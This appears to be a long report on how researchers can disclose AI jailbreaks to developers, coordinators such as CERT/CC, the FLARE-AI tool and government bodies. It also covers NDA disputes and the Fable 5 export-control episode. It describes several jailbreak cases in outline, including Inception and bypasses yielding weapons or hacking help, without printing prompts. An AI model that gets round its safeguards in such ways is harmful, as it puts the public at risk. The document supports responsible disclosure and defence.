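Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside pressure explains why Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks so differently from weapons jailbreaks. The timing fits, since the open program followed the government's action by only weeks. But the difference may also arise because security researchers already expect to publish their work and defenders can use what they publish, whereas a published weapons jailbreak gives the public little it can use. The timing doesn't show which mattered more.

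### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google pays bounties for some AI flaws, but it asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the top payment goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds that bonuses can bring it to $30,000. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explained that the company excludes jailbreaks from the bounty because feedback sent from inside the product includes details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need those details to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model over the long term.

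Barton-Cooper and Gleave could use Google's feedback buttons to give a response a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action". Google did not acknowledge the report or provide a way to track it. On a second form, for unlawful content, Google warned that it might take no action. Neither the buttons nor the form had a place to describe the method, so a researcher could flag one bad answer but not explain that the same technique works on hundreds of questions.

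Google's point about metadata is reasonable and explains why the company prefers a report tied to a conversation, but not why the receipt is missing. A finder who has already closed the conversation should not generate the harmful answer again just to have something to flag.

Meta offers even less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) recorded that Meta limited its bounty to privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that Meta still excluded jailbreaks, and mentioned no other Meta channel for reporting them.

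SpaceXAI, then called xAI, published a contact file for security researchers that directed jailbreaks to a "safety" mailbox and product flaws to a bounty that pays between $250 and $20,000. The file's expiry date was 7 June 2026, so a finder should look for a newer version. The company also makes a general promise on xAI's *Trust & Safety* page to "take every report seriously."

Barton-Cooper used this official route in October 2025 to report the universal jailbreak, and received only an automated reply. His email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. SpaceXAI may have read the report and fixed the flaw without telling him, but he had no way to know. Someone in that position can't judge whether the public is still at risk or whether to warn anyone else.

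Some researchers go to the press. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) described a simple prompt that the security company Mindgard had used on SpaceXAI's Grok after the same trick worked on ChatGPT. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, though Mindgard said enough attempts could succeed. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios. Axios did not report whether Mindgard had contacted the company first, so this can't be counted as another ignored report. The episode does show the risk of going to the press early, because the jailbreak still worked for Mindgard's researchers the weekend before the story ran.

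### Developers of open-weight models

A developer can't recall released weights, so it can use a report only to improve the next release. Other companies often run the same model for their own customers, and each can add filters to its own service. The finder may therefore need to write to the larger hosts as well as the developer.

There is little published research on how these developers handle jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found that only 8 percent of the model developers in their sample of AI companies had no reporting channel, and 48 percent mentioned AI vulnerabilities or included AI products in their scope. The study doesn't give separate figures for open-weight or Chinese developers, but its results suggest that a finder can usually reach a security team, though the team may have no stated policy on jailbreaks.

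Many companies publish a security contact in a standard website file called security.txt. If the developer has published no terms for reports, the finder has no promise of confidentiality, credit or a reply, and should leave the working prompt out of the first message.

DeepSeek's statement to CERT/CC about the two 2025 jailbreaks shows that a coordinator can get a Chinese developer to reply, though a researcher the company doesn't know may find it harder to get a reply alone.

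### The dispute over NDAs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to how long the NDAs last and whom they exclude. A traditional embargo ends after a few months and lets the researcher warn other affected parties in the meantime. The NDAs in the two companies' weapons programs have no end date and still apply after the problem is fixed.

A finder who signs OpenAI's NDA, submits a prompt and later learns that it also works on a Google model might breach the contract by warning Google. The finder also couldn't safely tell a government agency that several companies share the weakness. The NDA therefore does more damage the more models a jailbreak works on. Policymakers and the public also can't see how often companies receive serious reports or how quickly they act.

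Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organization what is wrong with it, especially when the organization may not pay them. Some potential testers seem to agree. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in this kind of testing but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". That is one anonymous comment, but many jailbreakers publish on X, which the NDAs are supposed to prevent.

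Developers have a good reason to want some secrecy. Anyone who sees a working jailbreak on social media can use it until the company blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack planning. Secrecy can still be useful after a fix, since an old prompt can help someone write a new one.

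This supports keeping prompts and harmful answers secret for a long time, but not forbidding a researcher to warn another company that has the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a contract that would keep the prompts and answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. Anthropic's cyber program goes further and has no NDA.

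Before signing anything, a finder who already has a jailbreak should get the company to state in writing whether the NDA covers work done before joining the program, whether the finder may tell other affected developers or a government agency, and what happens if the company rejects the report. If the answers are unacceptable, the finder can warn the other affected companies before signing, or use a route that requires no signature.

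### The problem of weak reports

Developers also worry about the volume of reports. In October 2026 Google suspended its bounty for open-source software after people submitted large numbers of AI-generated reports, most of them invalid. Garland (2026) writes in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that many such reports describe flaws that don't exist or that nobody could exploit. The curl software project, Intel and HackerOne had already suspended programs. Google plans to announce in early 2027 what will happen to its program.

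That is strong evidence that open programs can become unmanageable, at least when they pay. Google had offered up to $31,337, so a person with a chatbot could send hundreds of guesses, hoping one would earn money. An unpaid program gives people less reason to do so.

Jailbreak reports are also easier to check in one respect, because the developer can run the prompt and see whether the model complies. Judging the answer is harder, because a specialist has to decide whether instructions for handling a pathogen would work, and few companies have many such specialists. Sorting through a large number of plausible but worthless reports about biology would take them a lot of time, which helps to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic choose their testers in advance, but not why they require those testers to stay silent permanently.

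Google's belief that jailbreaks need long-term work is a weaker reason to keep them out of a formal reporting system. If a fix will take a year, the company can ask for a longer embargo. It can also start looking right away for other people using the reported technique.

Refusing reports also carries risk. Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also warn companies against making legal threats or breaking promises to people who report flaws, citing an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

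### Disagreements over severity

Personal contacts can get a report read, but the developer may still dispute how serious the finding is. This happens to Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, even though it has found universal jailbreaks in models from all the frontier developers.

This account comes from one side and lacks the details a reader would need to judge particular disputes. Testers have a reason to see a finding as serious, just as developers have a reason to play it down. The developer may sometimes be right. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic at least gave others a way to check its view.

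A participant in a private program usually has no such opportunity, because the rubric is secret and the NDA prevents the participant from asking an outside expert whether the company applied it fairly. OpenAI's test of five questions is at least partly objective, since the model either answers them or doesn't, but the company still has discretion over partial successes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics in enough detail for a specialist to apply them. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled that expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the case would appear in published statistics. In the longer term, they would like an independent clearinghouse to do the grading.

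A detailed public rubric for biology would reveal which answers the developers consider most dangerous. A company could avoid this by showing the full version only to accepted participants and the outside expert. Developers would still need to make their own assessment, because they know their filters best and have to decide which problem to fix first. An appeal would mainly help researchers whose serious findings a company had wrongly dismissed.

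### Liability and unanswered reports

A company may also have a legal reason not to reply. Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, which is easier if the developer knew about the danger. Suppose a company confirms by email that a jailbreak gives useful help with a chemical weapon, then takes three months to fix it. If someone used the jailbreak in an attack during that time, the victims could use the email as evidence that the company knew about the danger.

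Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest concern about legal liability may be one reason reports go unanswered. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI retreated from that position after public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start.

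This shows that the incentive exists and that at least one developer cares about liability, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. An understaffed safety team or a badly managed inbox would also leave reports unanswered. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay people to find jailbreaks, which creates the sort of record that a company afraid of negligence claims would avoid.

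Not replying to a report doesn't give the company a very good legal defense. The finder still has a dated copy of what they sent, and even an automated reply is evidence that the company received it. A finder who gets one should save it with the log.

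## Reporting through a coordinator or an independent evaluator

A developer that ignores a stranger's email may still answer an organization it knows. A finder can send the report to an intermediary, usually a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which then contacts the companies. This saves the most work when many companies share the flaw. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) point out in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a responsible researcher might want to tell a dozen organizations about such a flaw, and that filling in all their forms could take a day or more.

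A go-between also helps when the company has no suitable channel for the report, as with Meta, or sends only an automated reply, as SpaceXAI did. Some go-betweens accept anonymous reports, which matters to someone who may have broken a company's terms of service while testing.

The drawback is that another organization then knows about the finding. If a flaw affects only one company and that company responds to reports, a direct report is faster and exposes the details to fewer people.

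Longpre and colleagues found that many AI flaw researchers didn't know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that even more didn't know about coordinators.

### A report through CERT/CC

CERT/CC takes reports through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online platform. Its form has 23 to 29 fields, 13 of them required, and the reporter can stay anonymous. The form also asks whether the finding is already public or soon will be. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this answer to decide which reports to handle first, but of the 12 systems surveyed, only CERT/CC and Google ask for it.

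Specialists at CERT/CC and the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which belong to the same institute, then review the report, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. If they think the flaw warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. Integrators are companies that build someone else's model into their own products, and a lone finder would struggle to list them all.

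Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, says that people who report a flaw usually see it in one system and don't check whether others have "the same structural weakness". Her team can make that comparison. A finder can therefore test only one model, write "other models not tested" in the report and leave the wider search to people who have permission to do it.

In 2025, CERT/CC published a single public note on two jailbreaks, one reported by David Kuszmar and the other by Jacob Liddle. Each jailbreak worked on several companies' services with almost the same wording. CERT/CC considered them "of low severity on their own" but thought that their spread across the industry made an attack more likely. A coordinator may therefore be interested in a technique that one developer regards as minor, and the report should mention early on how many companies it seems to affect.

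The note is less helpful about what the companies did. Its text includes DeepSeek among the affected services, but its vendor list marks the company "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, apparently based on DeepSeek's own statement. The list marks the other six companies "Unknown". Microsoft has no entry, although both jailbreaks worked on its Copilot. CERT/CC can deliver a report and publish the replies, but it can't make a company reply.

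McIlvenny says that CERT/CC can also give AI flaws CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Security teams use these numbers to check whether their software needs an update. The 2025 note has no CVE number, and one probably wouldn't have helped customers, since people who use a chatbot through its website have nothing to install. A CVE number would be more useful for a flaw in an agent or other software that customers run themselves.

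The last step is the public note. The 2025 note outlines each technique without printing the prompts. That seems reasonable for low-severity jailbreaks, but if a jailbreak reliably produces help with weapons, a skilled reader could rebuild it from an outline. Before sending a technique that dangerous, a finder should ask how CERT/CC would apply its exception for especially serious threats. CERT/CC may also need outside help to judge a model's answer about pathogens, because its main expertise is in computer security.

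### A flaw that came back

Kuszmar's jailbreak, which he named Inception, has since become part of a dispute with Anthropic. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) summarizes an IEEE Spectrum article about the case. A security researcher, evidently Kuszmar, worked with CERT staff at Carnegie Mellon and described seven ways to jailbreak large language models. The models gave him dangerous information on subjects including illegal drugs and uranium enrichment. Two of the seven methods worked on Anthropic's Claude. He reported them to the company, which marked them "resolved".

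A few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, he tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked on Claude. He thinks even the most basic blocklist would have caught them, and he says Anthropic did not answer his reports about the problem.

This is one person's account of one jailbreak, but the test was simple, and Anthropic could easily repeat it. There are several possible explanations. The company may have blocked the technique on the models it was offering at the time and lost the block when it replaced them. "Resolved" may have meant only that someone had closed the ticket. Or Anthropic may have decided that the answers were too harmless to block, which would fit CERT/CC's low severity rating, but it could have told him so in a sentence.

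The case also shows a gap in how coordinators handle jailbreaks. A software company that patches a bug normally carries the patch into later versions, so a coordinator can close the case once the patch is released. But an AI developer may replace a model and its filters several times a year, and each replacement can make an old jailbreak work again. CERT/CC last revised its note on 29 April 2025 and still reports there that vendors have altered their services to prevent the jailbreak.

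A developer can guard against a fixed flaw returning by adding the reported prompts to the tests it runs before each release. The finder can ask for this in the original report. Anyone who later learns that the flaw is back should tell the coordinator as well as the company, since the coordinator has the case history and can correct its public note.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre, Zhu, Ghosh and others released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 so that finders don't have to file the same report many times. The free, open-source website turns a finder's answers into a standard report and can then send it to several recipients. The team designed it after consulting 49 people from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC.

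The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. If the third answer is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or submitting such material can be a crime.

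Only six fields are required, fewer than half as many as on CERT/CC's form, but people with more to report can fill in up to 30. Several of the optional details help developers, who told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and where that person was, since local law may matter. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave a blank box for the rest.

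FLARE-AI does not keep a copy of the report on its server by default. The finder can create and download the report without giving a name and deliver it personally, or have the site send it through automated connections and official email addresses. The file is machine-readable, so a recipient can load it into its own tracking system without retyping it.

#### How much of the delivery works

In the launch announcement, Zhu and colleagues said the site was still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations. For the others, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. The paper instead describes a finished system in which a reporter can choose from dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators.

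FLARE-AI's connection to CERT/CC has the best evidence. Carnegie Mellon University lists VINCE among the pathways FLARE-AI connects to and credits one of its own engineers with building the link. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that the tool sends submissions directly into CERT/CC's process, though they still called the project early-stage. A finder who uses FLARE-AI should download the report, check for an acknowledgment from every recipient, and write directly to any that does not send one.

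There is little evidence yet that FLARE-AI gets more flaws fixed. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and the designers used their complaints to improve the form. Researchers have yet to study how it affects the number of reports and the speed of repairs.

#### Choosing recipients

The site preselects recipients based on what the report describes. This is convenient for ordinary flaws but risky for a hazardous finding, because the suggestions can include incident databases that publish what they receive. The finder should remove any recipient who can't help fix the flaw or warn those at risk.

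Each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak, even if all of them are careful. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the report, sending it to 12 recipients creates an 11 percent chance that at least one will. It is safer to send the technique only to those who need it to repair their models, and a general description to the rest.

### Databases and brokers

Nine of the 12 reporting systems in the survey behind FLARE-AI allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations. Their forms range from seven fields (OpenAI's Bugcrowd) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS).

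Anthropic's HackerOne form, the AI Incident Database and CERT/CC are the only three of the 12 options that accept anonymous reports. Of these, only CERT/CC takes reports about any company's systems, coordinates with other organizations and allows public disclosure. It is the strongest option for a lone researcher who wants to stay anonymous and has found a flaw that affects several companies.

The survey lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's Bugcrowd program as having some form of coordination, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect those competitors too.

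Four other organizations in the survey may look like suitable recipients. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) keep public records of what has gone wrong or could go wrong. Mozilla's 0DIN pays bounties for flaws in generative AI, so it is more like a broker.

| System | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others | Public disclosure | Required fields | Total fields |
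|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | No | Yes | No | 15 | 53 |
| AIID | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Yes | No | Yes | 7 | 19 |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | No | No | Yes | 6 | 13–19 |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities and hazards; incidents only if previously reported | No | Yes | Yes | 9 | 10 |
| FLARE-AI | All of these | Yes | Yes | No | 6 | 17–30 |

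AIID and AVID are poor places to report a dangerous flaw that nobody has fixed, because they publish reports and don't coordinate with the companies that could fix it. They become useful later, when a researcher wants a lasting public record of the flaw and can describe it without helping anyone reproduce it.

MITRE ATLAS passes information on and has no public disclosure route, so it is less likely to expose a finding. But it collects incidents, and someone who finds a jailbreak before anyone has misused it may have no incident to report. Many finders also won't know enough to complete the long form.

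0DIN suits a finder who wants payment and would rather not negotiate with each developer. Before submitting, the finder should ask which companies will receive the technique, how soon, and what 0DIN may do with it in the meantime. A broker may hold on to techniques that still work, as 0DIN did with 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5.

### Independent evaluators

METR, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Transluce study the behavior and risks of advanced models. They are natural places for an outsider to seek help because their specialists could judge a finding and may know the right people at the developers. It is much less certain that they will accept a finding from someone they don't know.

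None of the four appears among the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey, but they may still accept outside reports, since the survey chose the systems that people discuss most. Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, and Barton-Cooper say that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere to safely disclose a weapons jailbreak directly to developers. Gleave would have little reason to put it so strongly if FAR.AI ran a well-known mailbox for forwarding such findings.

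An evaluator may be more useful for making an introduction than for receiving the finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have needed personal contacts on the relevant teams to draw attention to their own findings. Someone at an evaluator could tell the finder whom to write to, or ask that person to look out for the message, without seeing the jailbreak.

The first email to an evaluator should leave out the technique. It can say which companies the flaw seems to affect, what broad kind of harm it could enable and which channels the finder has already tried. It should also ask whether the evaluator looks at outside findings and whether its contracts restrict what it could do with this one. An evaluator that tests unreleased models, as FAR.AI does, may have signed agreements that limit whom it can tell about a flaw in a client's model.

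The members of the Frontier Model Forum are the developers themselves. The Forum has brokered an agreement that lets them share information about jailbreaks and ways to stop them. A lone researcher is not a party to that agreement, but someone who reports a flaw to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can ask the company to share it with the other members through the Forum and to confirm that it has done so. The companies do not publish how often they use this channel, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to.

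A finder who relies on the Forum still has to contact affected companies that are not members and those that run open-weight models on their own servers.

### Proposals for a clearinghouse

Several groups have proposed a single organization that would receive dangerous AI findings and pass them to everyone who needs to know. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a US government coordinator, which suits findings that no company can fix, such as a capability that appears in many models.

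Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse for jailbreaks, run outside government. It would take reports year-round from users and researchers whose identities it had verified. It would grade each jailbreak against a rubric written with input from all the leading developers, and specialists would check whether the harmful answers were real. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would pay the finder, help with a public account of the work and publish statistics on how quickly each company fixed the problems.

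A clearinghouse would improve in some ways on what CERT/CC does now. In the 2025 case, X received its notice 33 days after the first companies did. A clearinghouse with existing contacts at every developer could avoid such delays. It would also give the finder an independent opinion on severity, which neither a developer's own program nor a public database provides.

The identity check would make reporting harder for some finders than it is at CERT/CC, which accepts anonymous reports. A person who fears a lawsuit or an attacker might not give a passport to a new organization. But the clearinghouse would have reasons to check identities, because it would handle weapons-related material and pay bounties, and paid programs attract many worthless reports. It could compromise by accepting short anonymous warnings from anyone and asking for identification only from people who want money or access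 to other material.

#### Paying for it

The US government supports part of the existing system. CERT/CC's 2025 note says the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsored it. O'Brien's coordinator would presumably also depend on public money. Public funding keeps developers from controlling the budget, but it exposes the work to changes in government priorities. A finder in another country may also not want to send a cyberattack technique to an organization funded by the US government.

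Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that participating developers fund the bounties. This is fair, since developers benefit from the reports and can afford to pay. But the clearinghouse would then be grading the flaws and publishing the repair times of the companies that fund its bounties, and a company that disliked its figures could leave and stop paying. Developers could reduce this problem by committing several years of funding in advance, or by paying into a common fund that no single member could cut off.

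#### Securing the findings

Any central collection of reports on unfixed flaws is a target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger and chose not to store reports centrally, so someone who broke into FLARE-AI would find much less to steal. But a website that doesn't keep reports can't be used to follow up with a slow developer or identify two reports of the same technique.

A full clearinghouse would have to keep records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared datasets that developers could use to train their filters. These datasets would contain many working jailbreaks, which developers need to block whole classes of attack. But the collection, combined with the names of the people who found the jailbreaks, would be more useful to a criminal or a hostile government than any single report.

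The clearinghouse could limit the damage by storing identities on a separate system and deleting the most harmful answers after specialists grade them. Developers usually need the prompt to reproduce a flaw, and they can generate the answer themselves under their own controls.

#### Making developers act

A coordinator's usual threat to publish becomes less credible as an AI finding gets more dangerous, because few people would believe that a responsible organization would publish a working route to a chemical weapon just because a company missed a deadline.

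The proposed statistics are a good partial answer. A clearinghouse could withhold all details of a critical flaw and still report that one developer took four months to fix it. Customers, journalists and regulators could then press the company to do better. This works only if the developer takes part or the clearinghouse can test the fix on its own.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect legal liability and regulation to give developers more reason to engage with systems such as FLARE-AI. But fear of liability may also lead companies to ignore reports. A clearinghouse might discourage this, since it would have its own dated record of what it sent. That record might also lead a cautious legal department to advise its company not to join.

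Governments can do more than persuade developers. CNAS reports that the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 after Anthropic did not immediately fix the reported jailbreak and disable access to the model. The restriction got a quick response, but a clearinghouse with a trusted rubric could have given officials an independent assessment before they acted. The clearinghouse would need a law, or a contract that developers had signed in advance, to enforce its own repair deadline.

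## Reporting to a government body

A government can order a developer to act, which a coordinator can't, but an unaffiliated researcher may have trouble finding an official who will take the report. Most government systems for public reporting are meant for software bugs, harm that has already happened, or companies that break the law, so they don't work well for a jailbreak that nobody has misused.

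### Where an outsider can write

| Route | Meant for | What the reporter gets |
|---|---|---|
| UK: NCSC form on HackerOne | Flaws in the NCSC's own websites and apps | No payment |
| UK: NCSC research mailbox | Introductions from security experts | No payment |
| US: CISA, through CERT/CC's form | Software vulnerabilities | Help reaching the vendor |
| EU: AI Office whistleblower tool | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Anonymity and updates |
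| California: Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Exemption from public-records requests |
| Japan: IPA | Flaws in software and websites | A coordinator contacts the developer |

#### The United Kingdom

The UK has two relevant agencies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps organizations defend themselves against cyberattacks.

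In September 2025 the two agencies published a joint position on "safeguard bypasses", their term for jailbreaks. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* explores how far cybersecurity methods can help with them. The agencies welcomed programs through which the public can report bypasses, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not call for people to publish bypasses, though the title of Infosecurity Magazine's article, *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, could be read that way.

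The agencies advised developers to define a clear scope, deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. According to Professional Security, the agencies drew partly on AISI's experience judging a public competition to attack AI agents. They warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that having a program doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left open how to judge a bypass when nobody knows where the model will run, and how companies should handle a bypass that works on several models.

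Both magazines describe this as advice to developers, with no offer from either agency to take reports. AISI's blog posts through October 2026 don't announce a channel for outside findings either. But AISI sometimes works with outsiders, and in November 2024 it launched a bounty for new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. A researcher who finds a jailbreak can therefore reasonably write to ask who at AISI would handle it, without describing the technique.

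The NCSC form covers only the agency's own websites and apps. The agency also runs a Vulnerability Research Initiative with outside experts. The Stack reported that the team wanted to hear from more of them, including people who use AI to find vulnerabilities, and gave the mailbox name "vri". A finder could introduce themselves through that mailbox but should not send the finding there.

#### The United States

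CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has long directed people who find software flaws to CERT/CC's form. Someone who has already filed that form probably gains little by also writing to CISA.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for national security risks. The department set it up as industry's point of contact with the government, so its closest relationships are with developers. A lone researcher should ask CAISI whether it accepts outside findings, and on what terms, before sending one.

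President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order as published in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury Secretary to form it in consultation with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and others. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily. The order contains no route for individual researchers.

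The White House launched its vulnerability clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that experts found the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first.

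CISA's place in federal AI policy is also unsettled. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was missing from a new White House AI task force in November. Experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. A researcher who sends a finding to "the US government" may therefore not know which office will end up with it.

#### The EU, California and Japan

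The European Commission opened the AI Office's whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions and updates through the tool. It mainly serves people who learn through their work that a model provider may be breaking the AI Act. A jailbreak alone doesn't prove a breach, so an outsider would have to explain which duty the company had neglected, such as reducing systemic risks from the most capable models.

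Unusually, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, lets any member of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report includes the date of the incident, a short description and the reason it qualifies.

Few jailbreaks would be reportable. The definition covers death or injury caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. A weapons jailbreak would normally become reportable only after someone had used it to cause catastrophic harm.

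Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) has taken vulnerability reports from the public since 2004, and a coordinator, JPCERT/CC, passes them to the developers. IPA also hosts the country's AI Safety Institute. The reporting system is for software and websites, so someone who finds a jailbreak should first ask whether it qualifies.

### What a government can do with a finding

An AI institute can reach several companies through its existing contacts. AISI has described collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it has evaluated a model jointly with CAISI. If an official at the institute takes a jailbreak seriously, the finder may not have to persuade each company separately.

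Government testers can also do things that would get an outsider's account closed. AISI can run a model with the developer's cybersecurity filters switched off to measure its underlying abilities. Under Trump's order, developers can choose to give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

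Officials may hear of a finding even if the researcher reports it only to the developer. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to take part in Gold Eagle. Before sending Anthropic the details, a researcher who wants to keep a finding from the US government should ask how the company applies that promise.

Some governments can also force a company to act. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The US government used export controls in the case of Fable 5.

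### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon jailbroke Fable 5, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a source who instead said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials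 that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

By Friday morning, senior officials including Bessent and the White House chief of staff were meeting about the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and defended the safeguards.

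The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic needed government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own employees, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. By about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone, just over a day after Jassy raised the finding.

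Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised in exchange to tell the government when it sees malicious use, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models. The same dispute also produced the severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

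#### Who was right about the risk

The government and Anthropic agree on the main dates but not on how dangerous the finding was. Officials believed the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, while Anthropic said it exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, sided with Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had worked with code containing known or deliberately planted flaws, and had made requests that defenders need a model to answer. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Most had not read the report, so the letter is better evidence of the profession's view of the controls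 than of what Amazon had found.

Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that other officials had considered too weak to leave in use.

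#### Who was right about the response

The administration says it imposed the export controls because Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). IAPP reported that officials called the controls a last resort after hours of pleading.

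A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic says the later letter also gave no specific details, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. But an administration official said the two sides had been talking for hours, since early Friday.

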